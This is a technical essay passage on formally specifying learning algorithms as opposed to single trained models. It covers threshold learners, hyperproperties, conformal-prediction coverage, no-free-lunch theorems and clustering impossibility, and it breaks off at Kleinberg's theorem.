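# Specifying the properties of learning algorithms rather than trained models

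## Learning algorithms, trained models and specifications

A learning algorithm is a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a trained model. The trained model is a fixed function that maps an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, to an output, such as a label or a decision. A specification is a mathematically exact statement of what an object must satisfy. Most specifications in machine learning concern one trained model, and a typical one requires that small changes to a photograph not change its label. A specification of a learning algorithm concerns the procedure itself, so it must hold across all the datasets and random choices the procedure may use. It might require that the returned models usually predict well on new inputs, or that no single person's record has much influence on the result.

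The difference matters in practice when a model is retrained on new data. Retraining produces a different function, so a proof about the old model does not cover the new one, whereas a proof about the learning algorithm covers both.

### From a dataset to a model

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the aviation, rail and car industries, describes two main differences between machine-learning components and ordinary software. First, data, rather than instructions, essentially determine how a machine-learning component behaves. Second, ordinary programs are essentially deterministic, whereas learning algorithms are stochastic, so running one twice on the same data can produce different models.

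In supervised learning, the standard setting, a dataset D is a list of n records z₁, …, zₙ, and each record is a pair (x, y) of an input and its correct label. A probability distribution P describes how likely different records are to occur. Researchers usually assume that the records are independent samples from P, meaning that they all come from this distribution and that knowing some of them doesn't help predict the others. A thousand patients picked at random from a population come close to meeting this assumption, but a thousand blood samples from the same ten patients don't. The learner has access only to D, although the people who will use the model care about how it performs on records drawn from P.

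The hypothesis class is the set of models from which the learner chooses. For a neural network it contains one function for every setting θ of the network's numerical parameters. A loss function ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on the record z; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Many learners look for parameters that make the average loss on the dataset small:

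L_D(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; z₁) + … + ℓ(θ; zₙ)]

The name for this strategy is empirical risk minimisation. Designers often add a term that penalises complicated models.

For a neural network no formula gives the minimum, so practitioners search for it step by step, commonly with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD starts from random parameters θ₀. At step k it draws one record zᵢ at random from the dataset and computes the gradient ∇ℓ(θₖ; zᵢ), which lists how steeply the loss on that record rises with each parameter. It then moves the parameters a little way in the opposite direction:

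θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇ℓ(θₖ; zᵢ)

The positive number η is the learning rate. For example, a model with a single parameter θ might predict θx, with loss (θx − y)². If θₖ = 1 and the record is x = 2, y = 3, the prediction is 2 and the gradient is 2x(θₖx − y) = −4. With η = 0.1, the new parameter is 1.4 and the prediction for the same input rises to 2.8. Such a step can increase the loss on other records. The steps help on the whole because the gradient on a randomly drawn record is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of L_D, which means the two are equal on average over the draw.

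The starting parameters and the draws come from random bits r. A learner is therefore a function of the dataset D and r, and A(D; r) is the model it returns.

### The threshold learner

A much smaller learner is enough to show most of the distinctions. Tassarotti, Vajjha and colleagues (2021), in *A Formal Proof of PAC Learnability for Decision Stumps*, motivate it with a blood test. A patient has a disease exactly when the level of some protein is at or below an unknown cut-off t, and a scientist wants to estimate t from patients whose condition she knows. Scale the levels to lie between 0 and 1, and call the patients with the disease positive. The threshold learner returns the largest positive point in the dataset as its cut-off, or 0 if there is no positive point:

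A(D) = max{xᵢ : yᵢ is positive}

It needs no random bits. For each cut-off c between 0 and 1, its hypothesis class contains the model that labels x positive if x ≤ c.

Suppose that t = 0.60 and that the dataset holds three positive points, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.52, and two negative points, 0.71 and 0.90. The learner returns 0.52. The resulting model labels all five points correctly, but it mislabels new points above 0.52 and up to 0.60 as negative. If P is uniform between 0 and 1, 8% of new points fall into that gap, so the model's error is 0.08.

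Delseny and colleagues classify such errors by their source. Approximation error arises when the hypothesis class doesn't contain the true rule, estimation error arises because the dataset is only a sample, and optimisation error arises when the search stops short of the best parameters for that sample. Here the class contains the true rule and the learner finds a minimum exactly, so the whole 0.08 is estimation error. A neural network trained with SGD can have all three kinds of error.

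Every cut-off from 0.52 up to, but not including, 0.71 labels the five points correctly, so the loss does not determine which one a learner returns. A second learner might return the midpoint between the largest positive and the smallest negative point, 0.615, which also minimises the loss. But 0.615 is above the true cut-off, and the threshold learner never returns a value above the true cut-off. So two learners can have the same hypothesis class, the same loss and a perfect score on the training data, but satisfy different specifications.

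### Four objects that a specification can describe

Anyone who wants a guarantee about the threshold learner has to choose which of four things it should cover, and each has its own requirements.

| Object | Example requirement |
|---|---|
| The algorithm on paper | For every cut-off t and every dataset with correct labels, the returned cut-off is at most t. |
| The code that implements it | On every list of labelled points, the program returns the same number as the definition. |
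| One training run | This run used the five records above, and no others. |
| The trained model | Every input within 0.05 of 0.30 receives the label positive. |

The requirement on the algorithm has a one-line proof that covers infinitely many datasets. Every positive point lies at or below t, so the largest of them does too, and if there are none, the algorithm returns 0, which cannot exceed t. The requirement on the model concerns a single function, with the cut-off 0.52, which happens to meet it. The same requirement around 0.50 would fail, because the model labels 0.55 negative.

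A faulty implementation of a sound learning algorithm can still produce the right model. Suppose a programmer writes a loop that keeps a running maximum, and starts it at the first point in the list regardless of that point's label. On the five points in ascending order, the program returns 0.52, which is correct, so inspecting the model will not reveal the error in the code. If 0.71 comes first in the list, the program returns 0.71, which is above the true cut-off.

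Tassarotti and colleagues worry about this gap. They write that most proofs in machine learning theory are pencil-and-paper arguments about idealised algorithms, and that mistakes in the systems people build from them can go unnoticed for a long time, partly because random behaviour makes testing difficult. Even the threshold learner is idealised, since its definition compares exact real numbers and a program compares rounded ones. One remedy would be to prove a property once, for the algorithm, and carry it over to every program that implements the algorithm correctly. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) proposes this as future work, based on a formal definition of what it means for a program to implement an algorithm.

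A training run needs a different kind of description because it happens over time. *Training Witnesses* (2026) represents a run of n steps by its parameter states θ₀ to θₙ, its optimiser states s₀ to sₙ and the data samples d₀ to dₙ₋₁. The optimiser state is what the procedure carries from one step to the next besides the parameters, such as the learning-rate schedule. The record also includes the random seeds, the numbers from which a computer generates its random draws, so each step is a fixed function of parameters, state and data. An auditor can then break the claim that a run followed an agreed procedure into n smaller claims, each being that the agreed step, applied to θᵢ, sᵢ and dᵢ, gives θᵢ₊₁ and sᵢ₊₁.

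### What verification needs

Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that an object meets its specification. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) describes the typical procedure as having three inputs: a system S, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ that S must satisfy in that environment. The result is either a proof or a counterexample. In one of the paper's examples, S is an automatic emergency braking system that uses a neural network to detect obstacles, E is the road with everything on it, and Φ requires the car to be more than a fixed minimum distance from any obstacle whenever it is moving. The paper places the requirement on the whole system because the network's own task, recognising an obstacle in an image, is very hard and perhaps impossible to specify exactly.

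For a learner, S is the map A, and E is whatever supplies the datasets and the random bits. Whether a property holds can depend on E. The threshold learner never returns a cut-off above t if E supplies only correctly labelled datasets, but this property is false if E can also supply datasets with one wrong label. For example, if a clerk wrongly records the point 0.90 as positive, the learner returns 0.90, and that dataset is a counterexample.

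Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, require every formal method to be sound, meaning that any property it establishes about a program is true of the program's actual executions. Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide for every program whether it is correct, so some verification tools need human help, some handle only certain programs, and others raise false alarms about correct programs. A tool may also be sound only under an idealisation, such as treating rounded numbers as exact real numbers, and Urban and Miné insist that its makers state such limits openly.

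### Learners in the literature on formal specification

Seshia and colleagues also sorted the specifications proposed for neural networks into ten kinds. Most, such as robustness and monotonicity, describe how the trained network behaves. Under monotonicity, for example, a network that approves one loan applicant must also approve an otherwise identical applicant with a higher income. Semantic invariance requires, for instance, that a network that finds a car in an image still finds it after the car has moved or changed size. Other kinds deal with fairness, the system around the network, the distribution of its inputs or the coverage of a test suite. The last kind is specifications on "the learning algorithms themselves". Seshia and colleagues give it three sentences and one example, Certigrad, in which Selsam, Liang and Dill used a proof assistant to find errors in training code. Three years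 later, Seshia's lecture slides, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (2021), kept the category and the example and spelled out the property: the gradients that the code computes must be unbiased estimates of the true gradients.

The 2018 survey mostly treated specifications on learning algorithms as properties that a single execution can refute. This fits the threshold learner's guarantee never to exceed t, but it fits the survey's own example, unbiasedness, poorly, because unbiasedness concerns an average over random draws and one execution gives only one draw. It also leaves out relational properties, which compare two or more runs.

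Other work of the period did not address learning algorithms. Kawamoto (2020), in *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, built a logic for stating the accuracy, robustness and fairness of classifiers and explicitly put the properties of learning algorithms outside its scope. Urban and Miné reviewed the field a year later and found that the large majority of formal methods verified trained neural networks. The methods that did address training all aimed at robust training, which tries to minimise the worst loss that a small change to each training input could cause. A stricter variant, certified training, minimises an upper bound on that loss, so a low bound proves robustness. But the proof covers only the model from one run, at its training inputs. Urban and Miné knew of no work on broader goals and asked for "stronger formal guarantees on the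 training process". They suggested verifying how a model's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs changes during training, and finding constraints on training that guarantee the resulting model has a desired property.

They described a gap in formal verification, not in mathematics as a whole. Writing in the same year, Tassarotti and colleagues could cite many theorems about when learners predict well, as well as algorithms with proved guarantees of privacy and fairness. Few of those proofs had been checked by machine or extended to the code that implements the algorithms.

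Verification research has continued to focus on single models. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports that research still concentrates largely on local robustness, meaning robustness around one given input. VNN-LIB, the usual specification language for neural networks, cannot express a property of several networks at once, so it cannot be used to state even that two training runs returned similar models.

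Aviation regulators already set separate objectives for learning algorithms and trained models. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) quotes two from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). LM-11 calls for "an analysis on the stability of the learning algorithms", and LM-12 calls for verification of "the stability of the trained model" across the conditions in which it will operate. A third objective, in EASA's concept paper, calls for applicants to verify that converting a model for its final hardware has not damaged its properties.

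EASA treats the two stability objectives differently when a company buys a trained model and converts it for its own hardware. It expects the company to verify the model's stability itself, but to look first to the supplier's documentation for the stability of the learning algorithm, presumably because the buyer has the model but never had the procedure that produced it. The sentence that states LM-11, the objective for the learning algorithm, doesn't include a measure of stability or a bound. To turn it into a specification, somebody has to decide which changes to the training data count and how much the models trained with and without those changes may differ.

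## The forms a specification of a learner can take

A stability requirement compares the models that a learner returns for different training data. Other requirements concern each returned model on its own, the share of training runs that succeed, or the learner's behaviour as its dataset grows. These specifications differ in what they quantify over, which determines what evidence could refute them and how much they imply about the particular model an engineer has trained. In the formulas below, φ stands for a model-level property, such as "the error is at most 0.1".

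### A property of every returned model

The simplest form requires φ of every model that the learner can return:

for all permitted datasets D and all random bits r: φ(A(D; r))

If the permitted datasets are the correctly labelled ones, the threshold learner meets a specification of this form when φ is "the cut-off is at most t", but not when φ is "the error is at most 0.1". If t = 0.60 and P is uniform between 0 and 1, as before, a correctly labelled dataset may contain only negative points. The learner then returns 0, and the resulting model mislabels 60% of new points. Such a dataset is very unlikely once n is large, but the specification must hold for every permitted dataset, however unlikely.

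A single run that violates a specification of this form refutes it. When there are infinitely many permitted datasets, showing that the specification holds requires a proof, because runs can test only finitely many of them.

### A property of most returned models

Accuracy requirements usually leave room for unlucky datasets:

Pr(φ(A(D; r))) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the n records, drawn independently from P, and over the random bits, and δ is the permitted failure probability. For some learners, a safety constraint takes the same form, with g(A(D)) ≤ 0 as the property φ, where g measures how much a model violates the constraint.

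The threshold learner's error exceeds 0.1 when no training point lies between 0.50 and 0.60. Each point misses that interval with probability 0.9, so all n points miss it with probability 0.9ⁿ. This probability is 59% for 5 points and 4.7% for 29. With 29 points, the learner therefore meets the specification for δ = 0.05, but it still fails the version that allows no exceptions.

The formula contains two probabilities. The inner one, the error inside φ, is over new points for one fixed model, and the outer one is over training runs. Merging the two gives the average error, which for 29 records is about 1/30, or 3.3%. A specification that bounds only this average allows every returned model to have an error of 3.3%, but it also allows one model in thirty to be wrong on every point while the rest are perfect.

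The order of "for every distribution" and "there is a sample size" also matters. Suppose t = 0.60 and the cut-off must be at least 0.50 in 95% of runs. For the uniform distribution, 29 records are enough, but if P puts only a millionth of its probability between 0.50 and 0.60, the learner needs about three million. So for every distribution that gives this interval some probability, there is a sufficient number of records, but no single number is sufficient for all of them. If the requirement is instead that the error be at most 0.1, 29 records are enough whatever P is, because where training points between 0.50 and 0.60 are rare, new points there are rare too, and mislabelling them adds little to the error.

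### Relations between runs

Someone might require that the order of the records make no difference:

for all datasets D, all reorderings D′ of D and all random bits r: A(D; r) = A(D′; r)

The threshold learner passes because the largest positive point doesn't depend on the order of the records. The faulty running-maximum program fails because it returns 0.52 for the five records in one order and 0.71 in another.

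Neither run refutes the requirement by itself. The run that returned 0.71 could have come from a learner that returns 0.71 for every dataset, and the output of such a learner doesn't depend on the order of the records. Likewise, the run that returned 0.52 could have come from a learner that always returns 0.52. Any single run is consistent with some learner that satisfies the requirement, so the smallest possible counterexample is a pair of runs.

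SGD can fail even this simple requirement. Take the one-parameter model from before, with θ₀ = 1 and η = 0.1, and let SGD pass once through two records in the order listed. If x = 2, y = 3 comes first and x = 1, y = 1 second, the parameter moves to 1.4 and then to 1.32. In the opposite order it stays at 1 and then moves to 1.4. If SGD instead draws its records at random, reordering the list can still change the model for given random bits, but it doesn't change the distribution of models over the random bits. The specification therefore has to state whether it compares models or distributions of models. Differential privacy, for example, compares the distributions for datasets that differ in one record.

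The general theory of such requirements comes from computer security. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace as the sequence of states a system passes through in one execution, and represents a system as the set of its possible traces. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, so it applies to a system's whole set of traces rather than to each trace separately. One example is noninterference, which requires that commands from users with a high security clearance have no effect on what users with a low clearance observe. This can't be checked from one trace, because it depends on what the low-clearance users would have seen without those commands.

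For a learner, a trace is one training run, from the dataset and random bits to the final model. "The cut-off never exceeds t" is then a trace property, while independence from the order of the records is a hyperproperty. More exactly, it is what Clarkson and Schneider call 2-safety, meaning that any violation shows up in some pair of finite traces. In k-safety, a violation shows up in some set of k finite traces. Their example of k-safety is a system that splits a secret into k shares and must not output all of them across its executions.

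They also prove that a k-safety property of a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the system running side by side. To verify that the threshold learner's result doesn't depend on the order of its training data, one can write a program that runs the learner on D and on D′, and prove that the two results are always equal. Existing methods for verifying single executions then apply, although the program to be verified is larger.

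Other hyperproperties have no finite counterexample. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a service agreement under which the mean response time over all executions must stay below one second. However slow the observed executions are, the others may be fast enough to bring the mean down. Similarly, observed runs can provide only statistical evidence against a guarantee that 95% of runs succeed. Even twenty failures in twenty runs do not logically contradict it, since each run has a 5% chance of failing, though the probability of such a series is about one in 10²⁶.

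A requirement that contains "there is" may also have no finite counterexample. For example, a requirement might say that for every run on a dataset with Alice's record, there is a run without her record that returns the same model. Two runs that return different models don't refute this, because the run without her record might have returned the same model with other random bits. According to *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, a survey by Finkbeiner (2023), each switch between "for all" and "there is" adds another exponential to the complexity of the general procedure for automatically checking finite-state systems, whereas requirements with only "for all" reduce to checking several copies of the system.

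Clarkson and Schneider also point out that removing some of a system's possible traces cannot break a trace property or a 2-safety property, because doing so adds no counterexample, but it can break other hyperproperties. Suppose a learner draws a number from 1 to 100, returns the cut-off 0 if the number is 1, and otherwise works as the threshold learner. With 29 records, it has an error above 0.1 in about 6% of runs. If an engineer fixes the random seed to make results reproducible, and that seed produces the number 1, every run will have an error above 0.1, although each of these runs was already possible.

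Relational properties can describe trained networks as well as learners. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) verify a property that compares two executions of one trained network. Whenever two inputs are close and the network is confident about one of them, it must give both the same label. They prove this by joining two copies of the network, and a counterexample is a pair of inputs. The proof covers only that network. In the corresponding property of a learner, each execution is an entire training run. Seshia's taxonomy accordingly lists the distinction between trace properties and hyperproperties separately from its categories of what a specification may describe.

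### The course of training and the limit

A specification can also cover the models that arise on the way:

for all D, all r and every step k: ψ(θ₀, …, θₖ)

Here ψ is a property of the sequence of parameters up to step k. Such a requirement is useful if someone may stop training early and use the model. Suppose the threshold learner reads its records one at a time and keeps the largest positive point so far, starting from 0. If the records are correctly labelled, its cut-off never falls and never exceeds t, so a model stopped early still labels no healthy patient positive. Inspecting the final model would not establish this, because a procedure whose cut-off rose above t and later fell could end with the same cut-off.

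These are safety properties. If a run breaks one, it does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair it. Liveness properties instead require that something good eventually happen, such as "the cut-off eventually comes within 0.01 of t". No finite stretch of training refutes this property, since the next record might be a positive point at 0.595. Adding a deadline, such as "within the first thousand records", makes a violation observable. The threshold learner then fails on some data streams, such as one in which the point 0.15 appears a thousand times.

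A further group of specifications describes what happens as the dataset grows without bound. The standard one is consistency, which requires, for every positive ε,

Pr(error of A(Dₙ; r) > ε) → 0 as n → ∞

where Dₙ is a dataset of n records drawn from P. For the threshold learner and the uniform distribution this probability is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which tends to zero, so the learner is consistent. But consistency places no requirement on any particular dataset. A learner that returns 0 until it has a million records, and works as the threshold learner from then on, is consistent too. Someone who trains it on half a million records gets a useless model from a learner that meets its specification.

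### From the learner to the model in hand

The form of a guarantee about a learner determines what it implies about one returned model. If every returned model has the property, it follows that this model has it, provided that the labels were correct and the program implements the algorithm. Later knowledge can weaken this conclusion only by casting doubt on those premises. Suppose the learner returned a cut-off of 0.52, and a patient with a level of 0.50 turns out to be healthy. Then t is below 0.50 and the cut-off exceeds it, which the guarantee rules out, so a label was wrong or the program has an error.

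Order-independence implies only that training on the same records in a different order would have produced the same model, which may be very bad. The hard case is the guarantee that most runs succeed.

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, faced the same difficulty. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value for 95% of samples. Neyman held that the 95% no longer applies to an interval once the sample is drawn, because the true value is an unknown constant and the interval either contains it or doesn't. He took the 95% to describe a policy instead. Someone who uses the procedure repeatedly, and each time acts as if the interval contained the true value, will be right about 95% of the time.

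The threshold learner yields such an interval. With 29 records and uniform points, the interval from the returned cut-off to 0.1 above it contains t for at least 95% of datasets. Suppose a scientist who does not know t gets the cut-off 0.52, which gives the interval from 0.52 to 0.62. The learner uses no random bits, so nothing random remains once the dataset is fixed. The model's error is either at most 0.1 or larger, and the scientist cannot tell which from the guarantee.

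### Coverage on average and coverage in one deployment

Split conformal prediction is a useful test case, because mathematicians know exactly how the quality of its results varies from run to run. The method adds a calibrated error margin to the predictions of a trained model f. It needs n further records that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For numerical predictions it works as follows:

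1. Compute the error |y − f(x)| on each calibration record, and sort the n errors.
2. For a target coverage of 1 − α, let k be (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and take the k-th smallest error as the margin q.
3. For each new input x, return the interval from f(x) − q to f(x) + q.

With 100 calibration records and a target of 90%, k is 91. If f predicts the length of hospital stays and the 91st smallest error is 3 days, a prediction of 12 days becomes an interval from 9 to 15 days.

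The proof that this works is based on ranking the errors. If the calibration records and the new record are independent draws from one distribution and no two errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 101 places when the errors are sorted. The interval contains the true value if the new error takes one of the first 91 places, which happens with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. The argument assumes nothing about f or the shape of the distribution, so the intervals for a bad model still reach the target, although they are wide.

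This 90.1% is an average over both calibration sets and new records. But a hospital draws one calibration set and uses the resulting margin for all its patients. Its coverage is the share of new errors that are at most q. When errors are continuous, the percentiles of the 100 calibration errors are random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the 91st smallest of them. It therefore follows the Beta(91, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points.

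Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derived an exact formula for the tails of this distribution. The formula implies that about 45% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%, and about 5.5% give coverage below 85%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if errors can be equal, the Beta distribution is a lower bound on the coverage.

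Coverage can fall further below its target when the calibration set is small. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) gives an example where the target is again 90% but there are only 30 calibration records. Coverage then falls below 85% with probability 0.15 and below 80% with probability 0.04. With 1,000 records it typically lies between 88% and 92%, so *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) recommends about that many.

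Vovk's remedy is to keep the two probabilities apart in the specification. A method is (ε, δ)-valid if, for every distribution,

Pr over datasets (Pr over new records (the interval contains the true value) ≥ 1 − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, coverage may fall below 90% for at most 5% of calibration sets. The usual margin, the 91st smallest of 100 errors, fails this requirement because coverage falls below 90% for 45% of calibration sets. The 96th smallest error reduces that share to 2.4% and passes, but it makes the intervals wider. With more calibration data, a margin close to the usual one can also pass. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which bounds the states a dynamical system can reach, uses the Beta distribution to compute how many calibration records a stated confidence requires.

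In *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, Duchi (2025) gives a short proof that does not need the Beta distribution. Coverage can fall more than γ below the target only if the calibration set contains far more small errors than expected. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the averages of independent quantities, the probability of this is at most e^(−2nγ²). With n = 1,000 calibration records, the probability that coverage is more than 4 percentage points below the target is at most 4.1%.

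Full conformal prediction is a related method that doesn't set records aside. It uses the record whose label it is predicting both to fit the model and to calibrate, as *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes. It also reaches its target coverage on average, but according to Duchi, it cannot in general guarantee good coverage for the dataset at hand. In principle, an average of 90% could come from nine datasets in ten with complete coverage and one with none. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) cites a result by Liang and Barber that establishes coverage for the given dataset if the learning algorithm is stable.

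Even for the split method, the Beta distribution depends on independent records from one distribution. A calibration set with many blood samples from a few patients violates this. Ramos and colleagues measure how far the actual distribution of coverage then departs from the Beta distribution, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that the average coverage changes by at most this distance. Even when the average changes little, coverage can be very low for some calibration sets. Suppose that coverage follows the Beta(91, 10) distribution for 95% of hospitals' calibration sets but is only 50% for the other 5%, so that those hospitals' intervals miss the true value half the time. The average falls by only about two points, to 88%.

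New patients may also differ from the calibration patients. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) covers the case where the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and labels does not. The method gives more weight to calibration records that resemble the new inputs. The analysis first assumes that we know how much more common each kind of input has become, and that this ratio has a known upper limit.

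### When a reliable learner is evidence for a good model

Most people would still say that a model from a reliable learner is probably good. Neyman's objection shows that this does not follow from the guarantee alone. For the scientist with 29 records and a cut-off of 0.52, the argument needs the following premises:

1. The algorithm returns a model with an error of at most 0.1 in at least 95% of runs, if the records are independent draws from P.
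2. The program that ran implements the algorithm.
3. The model came from a run on records drawn in that way, and nobody picked it out of several runs because of how it had turned out.
4. New patients come from the same distribution P.
5. Nothing else that the scientist knows about the dataset or the model bears on whether this run was one of the failures.

The conclusion is that she should be at least 95% confident that the model's error is at most 0.1. The first premise comes from a theorem, and the second from a correctness proof for the code. The third is a historical claim, which a buyer who receives only the finished model may be unable to check. The fifth turns a frequency into a degree of confidence about a single case. Because it concerns what she knows, a new observation can make it false even if the algorithm, the code and the model stay the same.

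The training data can make 95% confidence unjustified. Suppose that the smallest negative point among the 29 records is 0.72. The true cut-off, t, then lies somewhere between 0.52 and 0.72. If every value of t was equally likely beforehand, every value in this gap is equally likely now, because each explains the labels equally well. The error is at most 0.1 only if t is at most 0.62, which has a probability of one half. The scientist should therefore be only 50% confident that the error is at most 0.1, even though the learner succeeds 95% of the time. Had the smallest negative point been 0.58, she could have been certain that the error was below 0.06. Her confidence can differ from 95% because the guarantee averages over datasets with wide and narrow gaps, whereas she can see how wide the gap is in her own data.

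A single new patient can also be decisive. If a patient with a level of 0.65 has the disease, then t is at least 0.65 and the model's error is at least 0.13. The 95% guarantee for the learner is still true, but it is no longer a reason to trust this model.

Selection is harder to notice because it can't be detected from the model itself. Suppose a clinic trains on 20 separate datasets of 29 records and keeps the model with the lowest cut-off, which gives the fewest positive diagnoses and so the lowest treatment costs. Each run has a 4.7% chance of an error above 0.1. The kept model has such an error whenever at least one of the 20 does, which has a probability of 62%. If the clinic reports only the run it kept, a reader would put the probability at 4.7%.

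A doctor's knowledge about a patient can invalidate the inference even if the model is good overall. Angelopoulos and Bates describe prediction sets that always contain the true value for group A, which is 90% of the population, and never for group B, the other 10%. Their coverage is exactly 90%, but a doctor who knows a patient belongs to group B knows the prediction is wrong. Vovk gives a milder case, a predictor with a 5% error rate that errs for 10% of men and no women, and remarks that both groups could reasonably object to the 5% figure.

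Vovk proved that, without assumptions about the distribution, no useful learner can offer a guarantee that holds separately for every possible input, whatever the facts about the patient. If inputs are continuous, a method that guarantees 90% coverage for each individual input must, for almost every input, return intervals of infinite length at least 90% of the time. For classification into ten labels, its prediction sets must contain nine labels on average.

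Designers can get guarantees for groups if they name the groups in advance. Vovk's method calibrates each group separately, so it compares a new man only with the men in the calibration set. Each group's coverage then reaches the target on average over calibration sets. Learning a patient's sex no longer undermines the guarantee, but learning that he is 85 still can, unless the groups were also defined by age. Dividing the calibration set also leaves fewer records for each group, and with 30 records the coverage in a given hospital can again fall well short of the target.

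## Why learners are harder to specify than models

Vovk's impossibility result limits what anyone can demand of a learner, and stating a demand formally is also hard. In *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA memorandum, Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) call it "almost impossible to construct a formal specification of ML programs". They cite Liang's informal attempt, in which a learner takes training data and returns a list of weights with an estimate of their accuracy, but find it unclear how to make this exact. This specification is also weak, because a learner could satisfy it by returning random weights and correctly estimating that they are useless.

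Several arguments support this pessimism. They differ a good deal in strength, and in some respects learners are easier to reason about than models.

### The right output is unknown for most datasets

A sorting program's specification gives the right output for every list. For a learner, the right output would be the rule that produced the labels, but many rules produce the same labels on any dataset.

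*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Each kind is either tasty or not. If a learner has seen the correct labels of six kinds, there are four possible ways to label the other two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it is entirely right under one labelling, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one, so its error averaged over the four is 1/2. The same is true of every other learner, including one that always predicts the opposite of what the data suggest.

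The no-free-lunch theorem extends this reasoning to random samples. Hirata (2026), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, checked a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David with the proof assistant Isabelle. For every learner A, and every number of records n smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution P such that

- some model has no error at all under P, and
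- with probability at least 1/7 over datasets of n records, A returns a model with an error above 1/8.

The proof takes 2n equally likely inputs and considers every possible labelling of them:

1. A dataset of n records shows the labels of at most n inputs, so at least half of the inputs remain unseen.
2. For any unseen input, pair off the labellings that differ only there. Both labellings in a pair give the learner the same dataset, so it makes the same prediction, which is wrong for exactly one of them.
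3. Averaged over all labellings, the error is therefore 1/2 on unseen inputs and at least 1/4 overall. Some labelling must be at least as bad as this average.
4. For that labelling, let q be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8. The average error is then at most q + (1 − q)/8, and this can reach 1/4 only if q is at least 1/7.

When the possible inputs far outnumber the records, as they do with photographs, every learner fails on some distribution P. Which distribution that is depends on the learner, since a learner that always returns the perfect model for P succeeds on P. No learner can therefore meet a requirement of high accuracy on every distribution.

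David Wolpert, who proved the original theorems in the 1990s, drew the stronger conclusion that all learners are equivalent on average. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he imagines two scientists who choose differently among the same favourite learners. One uses cross-validation, which compares learners on data held back from their training. Wolpert holds that we have no a priori basis for preferring this scientist's hypothesis to the other's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that his average gives every labelling equal weight. Under that assumption, the labels we have seen carry no information about the rest, so learning is impossible. They argue that Wolpert gives no good reason to think our world is like that. Their objection does not apply to the version that Hirata checked, which uses the average only as a step in the proof.

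Their own reply to the theorem is that many learners take two inputs, a dataset and a hypothesis class F, and that we should judge such a learner relative to F. If F is finite, empirical risk minimisation satisfies, for every distribution,

average error of the returned model ≤ lowest error in F + √(ln|F| / (2n))

where |F| is the number of models in F and the average is over datasets. A learner that instead picks the model with the most training errors approaches the worst model in F at the same rate. So one can prove that minimising errors beats maximising them, without knowing P.

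The threshold learner is accurate if a true cut-off exists, so it met the earlier accuracy requirement. It fails this one because it does not come close to the best available cut-off for every distribution. Suppose that patients have the disease when their protein level is between 0.40 and 0.60, so no true cut-off exists, and that P is uniform between 0 and 1. With many records, the threshold learner returns a cut-off just below 0.60 and mislabels nearly everyone below 0.40, which gives an error of about 40%. A cut-off of 0 would mislabel only the 20% who have the disease. With 1,000 records, a learner that picks whichever of the 101 cut-offs 0, 0.01, …, 1 makes the fewest training errors has an average error of at most 24.8%.

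This reply leaves open whether F contains a good model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of F needs its own justification, and that the separation between method and hypothesis class is much more contentious for deep learning. Their simple bound is also useless for most neural networks. For a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, ln|F| is about 22 million, so with a million records the bound on the excess error is 3.3, but the excess error cannot exceed 1.

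*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues instead that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. This may well explain why neural networks succeed, but it is an empirical claim. To use it in a specification, someone would have to turn "the structure of real problems" into a mathematical condition on P.

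### Reasonable requirements can conflict

Clustering is the task of sorting unlabelled points into groups. Without labels there is no error rate to bound, so a natural way to specify a clustering method is to say how its output should depend on its input. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered functions that take the distances between points and return a partition, meaning a division of the points into clusters. He proposed three requirements:

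- **Scale invariance.** Multiplying all distances by the same positive number does not change the partition.
- **Richness.** For every partition of the points, there are distances for which the function returns it.
- **Consistency.** If no distance within a cluster grows and no distance between clusters shrinks, the partition stays the same.

Scale invariance, for example, means that the function gives the same output whether the distances are in miles or kilometres. Kleinberg proved that no function meets all three requirements.

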